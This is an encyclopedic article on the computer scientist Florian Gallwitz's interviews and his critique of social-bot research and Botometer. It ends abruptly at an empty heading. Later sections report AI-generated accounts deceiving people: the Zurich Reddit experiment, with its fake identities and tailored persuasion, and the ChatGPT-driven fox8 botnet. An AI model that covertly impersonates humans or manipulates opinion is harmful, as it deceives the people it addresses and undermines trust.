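# Florian Gallwitz's German media interviews and opinion pieces on artificial intelligence

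## Who Florian Gallwitz is and where he has appeared

Florian Gallwitz is a German computer scientist and professor of media informatics at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg Georg Simon Ohm, a university of applied sciences in Nuremberg. Since 2018 he has commented on artificial intelligence in the German press, on radio and through a service that supplies journalists with researchers' opinions. His best-documented subject is social bots, programs that pose as people on social media and interact with users to manipulate opinion, which he doubts exist. He has also assessed what conversational software can do, and in 2019 and 2023 he commented on news about general artificial intelligence and the risks of AI research.

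In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement from February 2020 that answers ten questions on the subject, Gallwitz (2020) argued that belief in social bots had spread partly because people had unrealistic ideas of artificial intelligence. In particular, he thought they wildly overestimated how well machines could hold a conversation.

### Pattern recognition and dialogue systems

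Media informatics (*Medieninformatik*) is computer science applied to images, sound and interactive software, not the study of newspapers and broadcasting, despite its name. Gallwitz has an engineering doctorate, and in the 2020 statement he bases his authority on two specialisms and hardly at all on his professorship.

Pattern recognition is the branch of computer science that sorts data into classes, such as identifying a sound as the word "yes" or a scribble as a seven. A typical system learns from examples that people have labelled. It picks out measurable features of each example, finds which features go with which label, and applies what it has learned to new cases. If the examples are unrepresentative, its labels for new cases will be unreliable, even if its scores look exact. A tool that separates bots from people on Twitter works the same way, using features such as the number of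 posts per day. Gallwitz calls the detection of social bots a classic pattern recognition problem.

He also specialises in natural-language dialogue systems, such as chatbots, which interpret what a person says or types and reply. He developed such systems in academic research and in commercial settings, though he names no employer or product. At the time of his statement, a customer-service chatbot might pass a caller to the right adviser, or collect a customer number or flight number for a form.

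Gallwitz's experience with both dialogue systems and pattern recognition suited a story German newsrooms were covering in late 2018, about bots influencing political debate. Anyone who reports that bots have swayed a debate assumes that a program can pass for a person in a political argument, which someone who has built dialogue systems can judge. The reporter also assumes that researchers can tell such programs from human users, which is a pattern recognition problem. Gallwitz gives his experience in both fields as his reason for doubting the reports, and it is probably why journalists wanted to hear from him.

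Developers of the older customer-service chatbots wrote most of the rules and replies by hand. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and composes its answers piece by piece. Its release brought wider public interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual tasks. China Daily, in a report on a Chinese computer chip, described AGI slightly differently, as a machine's ability to *learn* any such task, which a machine might have before it could perform many of them.

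### The first interviews, December 2018

Gallwitz dates his serious interest in social bots to early December 2018, when Germans were arguing over the UN migration pact, a non-binding agreement on how states should deal with migration. The Berlin company Botswatch had announced that social bots were behind 28 percent of the tweets in that debate, but it did not publish the study.

Politicians quickly took up the issue. Ralph Brinkhaus, who led the conservative parliamentary group in the Bundestag, complained of a wave of untruths online and of emails to lawmakers that often contained the same blocks of text. He wanted measures against disinformation, according to DW's *Germany mulls social media bot crackdown* (2018). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had already called in November for compulsory labelling of social bots.

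Gallwitz says he gave several press and radio interviews that December, in which he expressed considerable doubt about the Botswatch figure, but he does not name the outlets. On 18 December he also asked on Twitter for an example of a social bot, and by his count the tweet drew more than 80,000 views. He then documented his investigations on the same account, so journalists could follow his argument without interviewing him.

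The field he had entered was, and remains, badly divided. Leibniz-HBI's *Glossary Entry on “Social Bots”* summarises a reference article by Gregor Wiedemann, who describes a major academic controversy, some of it conducted in public. Some studies attribute a quarter of all election posts on a platform to bots, while others identify none. A journalist could therefore find a qualified researcher to support nearly any position, and the choice of expert could determine what readers believed.

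### Three ways into the news

In an ordinary interview, the reporter chooses the questions and, in print or edited broadcasts, which answers to keep. An expert may talk for half an hour and be quoted for only two sentences.

Gallwitz wrote a guest article with Michael Kreil, a data journalist at the Infographics Group in Berlin who had been criticising social-bot research since 2017. It was published in German and English on 3 June 2019 in Tagesspiegel Background, a weekday briefing for decision-makers from the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel. The English version, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, argued that the research behind the idea of social bots was fundamentally flawed. Gallwitz and Kreil put their raw data and program code online, which is unusual for an opinion piece and let readers check the numbers.

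The editors labelled the article as opinion and introduced Gallwitz as a "media researcher". The note at the end lists him as a professor of computer science and media. Neither description mentions pattern recognition or dialogue systems, the two fields that qualified him to write it. A reader who saw only the introduction could easily have taken him for a communication scholar.

The remaining route is the Science Media Center Germany (SMC), which collects researchers' statements on current science news, often about a new paper, and supplies them to journalists. When an article in *Science* in October 2025 described safety gaps in the production of AI-designed proteins, Birte Platow commented on the ethics for the SMC, and two other members of the same AI centre, Clara Schoeder and Jens Meiler, also gave statements, according to TU Dresden's *Risks in the production of AI-generated proteins*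 (2025). The SMC also holds press briefings. Its *Einfluss künstlicher Intelligenz auf den Forschungsprozess* (2025) is the transcript of a briefing on how AI affects research, in which three researchers, joined by an SMC editor, take questions from journalists.

Editors who receive an SMC statement may print all of it, quote one sentence, or ignore it. An entry in the SMC's archive is therefore good evidence that a researcher commented on a subject, but not that the public heard the comment.

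### Four statements for the Science Media Center

Science Media Center Germany's profile page for Gallwitz, *Prof. Dr. Florian Gallwitz*, lists four undated written statements. Other sources help to date them.

The earliest of Gallwitz's statements appears to be about upload filters in the European Union's copyright reform. Article 13 of the draft required commercial platforms such as YouTube to hold licences for what their users uploaded, and made the platforms liable for infringements. Many experts concluded that platforms could avoid liability only by using upload filters, software that checks material before it goes online. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, Stephan Dreyer explained this for the SMC shortly before the European Parliament's vote at the end of March 2019. Gallwitz's statement probably dates from the same weeks. The subject was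 within his field, since a filter has to recognise a protected song or film inside somebody else's file. The title doesn't show whether he thought filters could do this reliably.

In August 2019 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented Tianjic, a chip that steered a riderless bicycle. They regarded it as a step towards AGI. The SMC gathered reactions under a heading that translates as "Chip allegedly paves way for artificial general intelligence". The editors added "allegedly" themselves, so journalists received the comments under a heading that already cast some doubt on the claim.

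His statement on Britain's corona app is the furthest from his specialisms. It concerned a preprint, a paper released before formal peer review, on how well the app worked. Contact-tracing apps like this one record which phones have been near one another and warn users who may have caught the virus. The SMC evidently thought Gallwitz could judge digital technology in general. His verdict on the study is unknown.

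Gallwitz's most recent statement for Science Media Center Germany, on the risks of current AI research, dates from 3 April 2023, according to the center's page for another contributor, *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*. The subject tags on that page include ethics, language models and general artificial intelligence. The statement came soon after the pause letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). Hutter heads a machine learning laboratory in Freiburg. Jessica Heesen of the University of Tübingen also contributed, so journalists had several researchers to choose from and did not particularly need to quote Gallwitz.

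Gallwitz's entries at Science Media Center Germany (SMC) stop in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Two later SMC briefings featured other speakers. *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), on whether language models lead to AGI, had a panel of Holger Hoos, Thilo Hagendorff and Michael Franke. In *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Kristian Kersting, Anne Lauscher and Jonas Geiping discussed the future of the technology.

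### Talks, and the list of appearances

Gallwitz's conference talks are not media appearances, but they help to date his interests. In 2021 he spoke at rC3, the online edition of the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hackers' association. In the abstract for his talk, *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, he described the alleged bots as almost exclusively normal people. He and Kreil used the same title for a paper. Christian Grimme, who also studies social bots, listed the paper among the references for a presentation in January 2023 at NFDI4Culture (2023), a German consortium for research data on culture.

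By 2024 Gallwitz was speaking about language models. The Pirate Security Conference's programme, *Talks*, lists him for an hour on the afternoon of 18 February. In his abstract for *Are Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Simply Tools That Replicate Patterns?*, he promised to review recent research on whether such models only repeat patterns or can learn and understand the world as people do. He also planned to discuss the consequences for security and false information, but did not indicate his answer to the title's question.

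| Date | Outlet or venue | Form | Subject | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Press and radio, outlets unnamed | Several interviews | The Botswatch figure | His own mention in 2020, without wording |
| Probably March 2019 | SMC | Statement | Upload filters | Title |
| 3 June 2019 | Tagesspiegel Background | Guest article with Kreil | Social bots | Full text in English |
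| Probably August 2019 | SMC | Statement | The Tianjic chip and AGI | Title |
| 14 February 2020 | Written statement, not a media appearance | Answers to ten questions | Social bots and chatbots | Full text |
| Between 2020 and early 2023 | SMC | Statement | British corona app | Title |
| 2021 | rC3 | Talk | Social-bot research | Abstract |
| 3 April 2023 | SMC | Statement | Risks of AI research | Title, date and subject tags |
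| 18 February 2024 | Pirate Security Conference | Talk | Large language models | Programme and abstract |

The table may be incomplete, because newspaper and radio archives may hold more interviews, especially from the years since 2022. A title shows only that Gallwitz commented on a subject, not what he said about it.

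## The dispute over social bots

Botswatch's claim that social bots had sent 28 percent of the tweets about the UN migration pact was quickly repeated as fact. On 16 December 2018 DW reported that the company had "found" this share, under the subheading "Bots behind over one-quarter migration tweets". The article quoted no researchers, only politicians from the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens, who all wanted action against bots. A speaker whose statement on the pact appears on the UN website also cited the figure without reservation, as an example of targeted disinformation.

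Botswatch refused to name any of the accounts it had counted. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, it cited data privacy. That is an odd reason to withhold the name of a program, but it would make sense if the company feared that some of the accounts it had counted as bots belonged to people. The refusal strengthened Gallwitz's suspicion and prevented anyone outside the company from checking the figure.

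Some of the activity that politicians attributed to bots may have come from very active people. ISD (2018), which researches extremism, analysed the same debate on Twitter and YouTube and found that far-right and right-wing populist users played a disproportionate part in it.

### What Gallwitz was looking for

Gallwitz took his definition of a social bot from *Social Bots*, a preliminary study by Kind, Jetzke and colleagues (2017) for the German parliament's office of technology assessment. The definition requires a bot to interact with users automatically, but Gallwitz would have counted even liking or retweeting posts that contained certain keywords as interaction.

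Gallwitz still left out accounts that many people would call bots, so his statement that he had not found one social bot anywhere in the world is narrower than it sounds. In 2018 BuzzFeed reported on a network of about 70 fake Twitter accounts that praised homeopathy, probably run by one person and possibly with some automation. Gallwitz did not count them because they apparently never interacted automatically with real users. He also accepts that Twitter contained many commercial spam accounts, some of them probably highly automated, that advertised pornography or cryptocurrency scams.

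Bot researchers often use a wider definition. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) define a social bot as any social media account that is wholly or partly automated, whatever its purpose. By that definition, a politician whose account automatically posts links from a news feed runs a social bot. Varol (2023) argues in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that researchers have to settle such questions before they can make a proper estimate or compare their methods.

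### Kreil and the Tagesspiegel article

Kreil had presented his criticism in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2017. In a blog article a year later, he traced the findings to a small circle of researchers whose methods, he argued, misclassified countless people as bots. Gallwitz came across Kreil's work while looking into Botswatch, and the two began investigating together.

Gallwitz and Kreil's simplest test was to ask researchers for an example of a social bot. Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, who had warned the public about bots, could not name one. Neither could researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen, who had published a simulation in which a few bots were enough to sway opinion. Tobias Keller of the University of Zurich and Ulrike Klinger of the Freie Universität Berlin had reported almost 83,000 social bots among the Twitter followers of German parties. Keller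 sent four hand-picked accounts as examples. All four belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics, and Gallwitz and Kreil saw no sign of automation in any of them.

The two men published these answers in their Tagesspiegel Background article of June 2019. The headline, "The Social Bot Fairy Tale", presented the matter as settled, while the introduction attributed to them the claim that there was no evidence for bots. No reply from a bot researcher ran with the article, and Klinger's opinion appeared only in the two men's summary.

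Tagesspiegel readers had seen Klinger's side five weeks earlier, however, in a supplement that her university produced for the newspaper. Neither side had to answer the other there. In the supplement's English version, Freie Universität Berlin's *Dangerous Loudspeakers* (2019), Klinger says that bots "are used in all major elections these days" and that algorithms control 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts. She thought that bots could make a minority opinion look like the majority's and so discourage other people from speaking. Two colleagues at her university considered the danger smaller but did not doubt that the bots existed. The university published the English version two weeks after the "fairy tale" article and did not mention the article's objections.

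### Four detection errors

In his 2020 statement Gallwitz describes four mistakes that, in his view, account for nearly all the published numbers.

One method of identifying social bots is to count anyone who posts more than a fixed amount as a bot. The usual limit was 50 tweets a day, which the Oxford professor Philip Howard had popularised. Many people exceed it, and Gallwitz gives the member of parliament Johannes Kahrs and the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann as examples.

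Another supposed sign of a bot is eight digits at the end of an account name. The London *Times* relied on it in November 2019 for an article about an "army" of bots following British politicians. But Twitter itself was adding the digits. A new user who entered the name Hans Meier might become @Hans28345136, and many newcomers did not know they could change the handle.

Observers also took clusters of new accounts during political unrest as evidence of bots. When Evo Morales fell from power in Bolivia in November 2019, many people accused his opponents of using bots. Gallwitz found that instructions circulating on Facebook had told those opponents to open Twitter accounts so that the world would hear them. The accounts were new, and often had eight digits in their names, because real people had just joined.

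The remaining error, which affects far more of the academic literature, is accepting an automatic detector's output without checking it. The detector was usually Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts by how automated they appear.

### How Botometer produces a number

Like other pattern recognition systems, Botometer learned from labelled examples. It measures more than 1,000 features of an account, such as its posting times and its contacts, and passes them to a large set of decision trees, each of which classifies the account as a bot or a human. In early versions, the score was the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot. The tool's developers, Yang, Varol and colleagues, report in their chapter *Social Bots* (2023) that users very often mistook this fraction for the probability that the account was automated.

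To estimate how many bots took part in a debate, researchers typically score every account, pick a threshold and count the accounts above it. This method can greatly overstate the number of bots. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool catches 90 percent of the bots but also flags 10 percent of the human accounts. It will flag 900 bots and 9,900 human accounts. The researchers will report that 10.8 percent of the accounts are bots, but eleven out of every twelve flagged accounts will be false positives.

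The 10 percent error rate in this example is close to what the two critics measured. In their 2019 article, Botometer flagged as bots 60 of 515 accounts of members of the German parliament, 7 of 68 Nobel laureates and a third of the staff of the news agency dpa. It also missed real bots, such as @big_ben_clock, which had been tweeting the chimes of the London bell for ten years.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, add a theoretical objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an account with a given score is a bot depends on how common bots are in the first place:

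P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the quantity the researcher wants to measure. Botometer's developers set it at 15 percent when they introduced a probability score, relying on their own 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the results by hand. Klinger gave the same range in 2019, and *A new sociology of humans and machines* repeated it in 2024.

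The objection is sound for studies that only count accounts above a threshold. It would matter much less if bots and people received clearly different scores, but their scores overlap. A researcher could correct the count by checking a sample by hand, as the critics did next.

### Checking 109 accounts

Keller and Klinger analysed 838,026 followers of seven German parties in 2017 and classed 9.9 percent as social bots during the election campaign. Because they did not share the list, Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers again in May 2019 and found 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once. At the original study's threshold of 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, Botometer flagged 270,572 of them, or 51.8 percent. At the more common threshold of 2.5, it flagged 67 percent.

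Either the parties had acquired an enormous number of bots in 20 months or the tool was unreliable. To find out, Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, 109 in total. They read the tweets, looked at conversations with other users and checked the timing of posts. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was apparently enough for a very high score. Others had been inactive for months. Six had posted at least one tweet through a game app, and a local branch of the Christian Democrats often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter.

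Finding no social bots among the 109 sampled accounts is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with up to about 7,300 social bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts. If a share *p* of the flagged accounts were social bots, the chance of finding none in a random sample of this size would be (1 − *p*)^109, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 2.7 percent. Taking every 2,500th account is not a random draw, but it covers the whole range of scores evenly, so the bound is a fair approximation.

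The other 251,419 accounts were not checked. Gallwitz and Kreil assume that Botometer does no worse than chance, meaning that bots are at least as common among the accounts it flags as among the rest. They conclude that the best estimate of the number of bots among all the followers is zero. On their assumption, the 2.7 percent limit would apply to all the followers, allowing at most about 14,000 bots, compared with 83,000 in the original study.

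But their own results make that assumption doubtful. When they tested Botometer on known automated accounts that same month, it caught only 39.3 percent of those listed by Botwiki, a directory of bots, while it flagged 67 percent of party followers at the usual threshold. If any bots among the followers resembled Botwiki's, they were more likely to be in the unchecked half. Malicious bots might, however, look quite different from the harmless ones in a directory.

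The check shows that counting flagged accounts as bots is not a valid method. It does not rule out bots among the parties' followers, and it does not directly test the 2017 list, which probably came from a different version of the tool. Botometer certainly changed in those years. It misclassified 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter in April 2018 and 0.4 percent in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans.

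### The vaccine accounts

The 2022 paper includes a second check, which used original data from a study by Adam Dunn and colleagues. They had examined whether bots spread criticism of vaccines on Twitter and concluded that their role was limited. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of the study's roughly 5.1 million accounts, and Dunn gave Gallwitz and Kreil the list. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 accounts, of which 11 no longer existed.

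Of the remaining 121, they judged 116 to be people or organisations with no trace of automation. Many were doctors or scientists using their real names. At least two accounts had entered the study because they retweeted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The other five accounts were partly automated, including a feed of Dutch research jobs, and none of them spread anti-vaccine propaganda.

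This is better evidence than the party followers provide, because the original researchers had counted these same accounts. The 11 missing accounts weaken it, however, because Twitter removed accounts for manipulation, and any malicious bots in the sample could have been among them.

Other researchers also found many false positives. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser showed that Botometer's scores were imprecise, especially for languages other than English, and varied over time (Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2020). The 2022 paper cites a study of the debate on masks in which researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29.

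### The researchers' replies

Botometer's developers concede much of this. Yang and colleagues write that accuracy declines when accounts differ from the training data, and they advise against choosing an arbitrary threshold and calling every account above it a bot. They recommend comparing the distribution of scores between groups or, for high accuracy, labelling accounts from the debate in question and training a new detector on them. Many researchers had not followed this advice, which would have prevented most of the errors that Gallwitz describes.

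Emilio Ferrara, another of the developers, defends the tool's record more firmly in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). He cites an independent test in which an early version caught more than 90 percent of the bots in most collections, and says a later version fixed its weakness at detecting unfamiliar types of bots. These results contradict Gallwitz's remark that Botometer's scores are hardly distinguishable from random numbers. But they measure how many known bots the tool catches, and a tool can catch most of them while also flagging thousands of people as bots.

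Cresci and colleagues, who include Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Botometer team, give the most direct answer. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams and do not represent ordinary users. This objection is fair for the Nobel laureates and members of parliament, but the party followers and the vaccine accounts were mostly ordinary users.

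They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the criteria for a bot within one paper and publishing no rules for their labels. For example, the two counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, although Botometer is meant to detect partial automation. This affects the exact error rate but doesn't make the original counts reliable. Even if all five partly automated vaccine accounts count as bots, 96 percent of the accounts checked were still false positives. It would have been a stronger design to have several people label the accounts independently, because Gallwitz and Kreil were both known sceptics. They did publish the list with their comments, so readers can look for mistakes.

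The reply is most convincing when it disputes the paper's conclusion that "the field of social bot research is fundamentally flawed". Gallwitz and Kreil examined one detector. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act together, and Cresci and colleagues point to cases where platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots. Cresci and colleagues also note that Gallwitz and Kreil repeatedly cite their own unpublished work. One sentence in the 2022 paper gives five references for the long-known problem of false positives, and four of them are talks or articles by Kreil or by both men.

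Yet according to the same reply, bot detection is far from solved and there is no scientific consensus on whether bots influence people. The 2018 newspaper reports about Botswatch mentioned neither point.

### Hegelich's middle position

Simon Hegelich, a professor of political data science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), accepts that social bots exist but thinks people often overestimate the danger. According to TUM's summary of his interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he sees a risk that bots can make some topics seem more relevant than they are, which he regards as a general problem of algorithm-controlled social media. An earlier interview with him, in September 2017, was headlined *No need to panic*.

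Gallwitz disagrees even with this modest version. He argues that automated posts are dull and repetitive, so an account that sends many of them loses followers and reach. In his view, anyone who wanted to influence a country would do better to hire witty writers. He also thinks that large numbers of accounts without followers could not push a topic into Twitter's trends, because the ranking algorithms apparently factor in a user's reputation. His argument about losing followers is plausible, but his argument about trends is a guess about software he could not inspect. Outsiders now have little chance of testing that guess, because the platform, renamed X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023.

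### Conspiracy theory and deception

Gallwitz calls the belief in social bots a conspiracy theory and compares it to the one about chemtrails, the supposed poisons in aircraft vapour trails. He also likens the lists of supposed signs of a bot to those used in the witch hunts. The comparison fits well with how some defenders of the belief responded when nobody could produce a bot. They replied that bots had evolved until they were practically indistinguishable from people, a claim no search could refute.

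The comparison is unfair to the research. Botometer's developers published their methods, let outsiders test the tool and revised it after criticism. Covert groups of fake accounts also exist, as the homeopathy network shows, and the open question was how many of the accounts were automated.

Gallwitz is right that the word "bot" had become an insult. In February 2020 the Social Democrats in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia said that the far-right AfD was attacking them with fake bots that used pictures of dogs. Gallwitz searched and found one critical Facebook comment, from a woman with a dog in her profile picture. Leibniz-HBI notes that people use the word to stigmatise others in a discussion. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of such accusations on Twitter, warns against treating them as evidence that an account is automated.

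Gallwitz's most serious charge is deliberate deception. He says he cannot judge how much of the research is incompetence and how much is intent, but he sees strong signs of intent in some publications. His main reason is that authors he contacted seemed fully aware that the accounts they had counted were not social bots. He was blunter in the abstract for his December 2021 rC3 talk, where he wrote of "ridiculous, pseudoscientific methods" and of researchers who regularly tried to hide their failure by withholding raw data.

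The evidence for this is thin, consisting mostly of his impression of private exchanges. Researchers can have other reasons for not sharing account lists, such as the privacy of the people on them. Keller's four examples look more like an honest mistake, since someone who knew he had no bots would hardly have sent accounts that were so easy to check. Withholding the data was bad for the science, whatever the motive.

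### A duty to label bots

Gallwitz called compulsory labels for social bots absurd. He believed that social bots did not exist, and compared the idea to rules on keeping yetis. He feared that a law would lend more credibility to the theory that social bots were real. Even if they did exist, he added, their operators would be as likely to comply as pickpockets ordered to wear a badge.

The pickpocket argument is stronger than the one about yetis because it does not depend on Gallwitz being right about the number of bots. It works against requiring operators to label their bots, but the Christian Democrats had considered making the platforms do the labelling. A platform has better data than an outside researcher, but it would still need a detector, and any detector with Botometer's error rate would publicly label large numbers of real people as bots. Germany legislated anyway, and Gallwitz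 and Kreil list the states' media treaty of 2020 among the laws passed in response to the supposed threat.

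## What chatbots can do: his 2020 assessment and later events

Gallwitz's checks could show only that the accounts he examined belonged to people. In his February 2020 statement, he also explained why he expected people to be behind the rest. He had never come across a social bot, so he imagined how he would build one and concluded from his work on dialogue systems that nobody could build one yet.

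In the statement, Gallwitz argued both that no program could hold a sensible political discussion and, separately, that automated accounts would lose their followers and reach hardly anyone. Large language models have since made such discussions possible. His argument about reach has held up better, although it leaves out some ways of influencing people.

### Why he thought nobody could build one

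A customer-service program with a fixed menu has to handle only a few inputs. Once people can type whatever they like, Gallwitz wrote, the number of possible inputs becomes enormous. A passenger who wants to change a flight might phrase the request in hundreds of ways, or break off halfway to ask about luggage. Developers wrote rules for the cases they could think of, watched test users say something else, and wrote more rules. According to Gallwitz, this took a lot of work even for a very narrow subject, and machine learning hardly helped. A program could learn to classify a sentence as "change of flight", but someone still had to decide what the program should do and say next.

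His example was Mitsuku, a chatbot that by his account had been recognized as the world's best in each of the previous five years. Its programmer had spent 13 years on it and written 350,000 lines of code. Still, it could pass for a person only briefly. Gallwitz thought the first question of any depth usually exposed it as a program, and Mitsuku was only meant for harmless small talk.

A political bot would have been harder still to build. People on Twitter argue about the day's news, and a developer would have needed weeks to prepare a bot for a new topic, but by then the argument would be over. The bot would also have repeated itself word for word, which Twitter could easily have detected with a hash table. A hash table stores a short code computed from each post, so Twitter could find identical posts without comparing every pair.

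Gallwitz relied on the same limits to judge whether an account was human, which was reasonable in 2020. If the account's owner understood what other users had said, used irony or sarcasm, and commented sensibly on current events, he concluded that automation could not produce that combination.

Dirk Helbing, the ETH Zurich professor who could not name a social bot, had suggested that intelligence services might have much better technology than the public knew about. Gallwitz replied that this needed no serious discussion. He was curt, but Helbing was asking people to believe, without evidence anyone could check, in programs far ahead of anything the American internet companies had.

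Gallwitz's account is accurate for systems built like Mitsuku, and he said several times that it applied to the state of the technology at the time. His remark about machine learning became outdated soonest. OpenAI presented GPT-3, the language model from which it later developed ChatGPT, in May 2020, about three months after he signed the statement.

### How language models removed the obstacle

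A language model generates its replies word by word, and nobody writes them in advance. Wolf (2023), in *Informationen zu ChatGPT und vergleichbaren Werkzeugen*, explains the procedure to staff and students at the University of Rostock. The program starts from the user's request, calculates how likely each word is to come next, adds the most likely one to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. It generates some words in pieces. Wolf simplifies a little, since chatbots usually pick at random among the likely words, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

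This removes most of the difficulties Gallwitz described. The model has learned from so much text that its developers don't need to write rules for each topic. An operator can paste in a news report from that morning and get a comment on it within seconds. Because the wording varies, a search for identical posts will miss most of the output.

Some of his suggestions for stopping automated accounts are still useful, however, because they don't depend on how well a bot writes. He proposed that Twitter compare IP addresses and ask for a unique phone number when someone opens an account.

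### What he said about ChatGPT

As late as July 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had not seen one credible example of a malicious social bot. ChatGPT came out that November, and Gallwitz then gave his view of it to the AI news site The Decoder for its article *Is ChatGPT making the social bot dystopia a reality?* The article is undated, but it places ChatGPT six years after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, so it probably appeared in the winter of 2022–23.

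Gallwitz accepted that the technology had changed. He said ChatGPT, and to a limited extent GPT-3, made it possible "for the first time" to generate freely worded tweets on current topics, or largely meaningful replies to other people's tweets. Someone could connect OpenAI's programming interface to Twitter's to create a bot that joined conversations by itself. In 2020 he had called this kind of bot far removed from reality.

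Gallwitz did not present this as a correction, and he didn't need to, because he had described what was possible in 2020 and a new technology doesn't make the old reports of human-like bots true. In the same interview he called those reports "pure fairy tales". But his mention of GPT-3 implies that the obstacle had begun to disappear within months of his statement, well before most people noticed.

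He still did not expect ChatGPT or similar programs to become the basis of political manipulation on Twitter in the foreseeable future. His first reason was that ChatGPT's prose was predictable and long-winded, "the flat opposite" of what succeeds on Twitter, where people respond to wit, provocation and novelty. His second was that tools could recognise text from ChatGPT quite reliably.

The Decoder presented Gallwitz much more favourably than a neutral report would have. The article opens with the fear that bots threaten democracy, then states as fact, without attribution, that social bots had been "dystopia rather than reality". It quotes no researcher who disagreed. It also says that he and Kreil had been studying bots since 2016, but Gallwitz dates his serious interest to December 2018. The Decoder was more careful in the summary box, where it called the existence and effect of social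 bots controversial and attributed the claim that evidence was lacking to Gallwitz.

The interview is his only documented detailed assessment of ChatGPT, and there is no record that he revisited the forecast about Twitter.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test of whether a program can take part in a serious argument. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, which had more than 3.8 million members.

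From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts, without members' knowledge, to measure whether the replies could change people's minds. Willison (2025) writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the replies before posting them. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, which cites the moderators and a draft of the study.

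Many of the comments relied on a false identity. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the researchers also had the models tailor arguments to individual users based on what those users had written on Reddit. The moderators learned about the experiment only when the team contacted them afterwards.

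These conversations went on for about four months, on contentious subjects, in a forum whose members come to argue, although by Gallwitz's 2020 account they should have broken down at the first probing question. The accounts also posted infrequently. Even if "dozens" means only 24 accounts, each posted less than one comment a day on average, so the old rule that 50 posts a day indicate a bot would have caught none of them.

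Because people reviewed the replies, the researchers could have stopped any that were absurd or gave the program away, so the experiment does not show that a fully automatic account would have lasted as long. It does show that AI could write the arguments, the part Gallwitz had thought impossible. A manipulator could also employ a reviewer, since one person can read far more comments than they can write.

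The experiment provides less evidence about persuasion. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Without a published study, nobody can properly check how often the comments changed someone's mind or how the researchers measured this.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws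 fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The need for secrecy hardly justifies inventing a rape survivor to win an argument with strangers, some of whom may have been survivors themselves. There is still a case for secrecy in this kind of research, since people who know they are reading a machine's arguments may react differently.

### A network that used ChatGPT

People began running such accounts outside experiments within months of ChatGPT's release. In the summer of 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, both of the Botometer team, first described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They named the network fox8.

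The operators had carelessly let some of the accounts tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which often begin with the chatbot describing itself as an AI language model. The researchers searched for that phrase and followed the connections between the accounts. The published version, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), reports that they then checked the accounts by hand, as Gallwitz had long demanded of bot researchers. They found a dense cluster of invented people who posted machine-written text and stolen pictures and interacted with one another.

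This network counts against Gallwitz's remark that tools could recognise ChatGPT's writing quite reliably. Yang and Menczer tried classifiers designed to do so, but these could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones. Tweets are short, so such tools have little text to analyse. A more careful operator would have deleted the refusals, so the number of similar accounts at the time is unknown.

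Fox8 is weaker evidence against his forecast about politics. It mostly promoted cryptocurrency websites, and Gallwitz had never denied that this kind of commercial spam existed. The accounts met two of the three parts of his definition because they posed as people and interacted automatically, but they did not meet the third, which was trying to shape public opinion.

### Would anyone read them?

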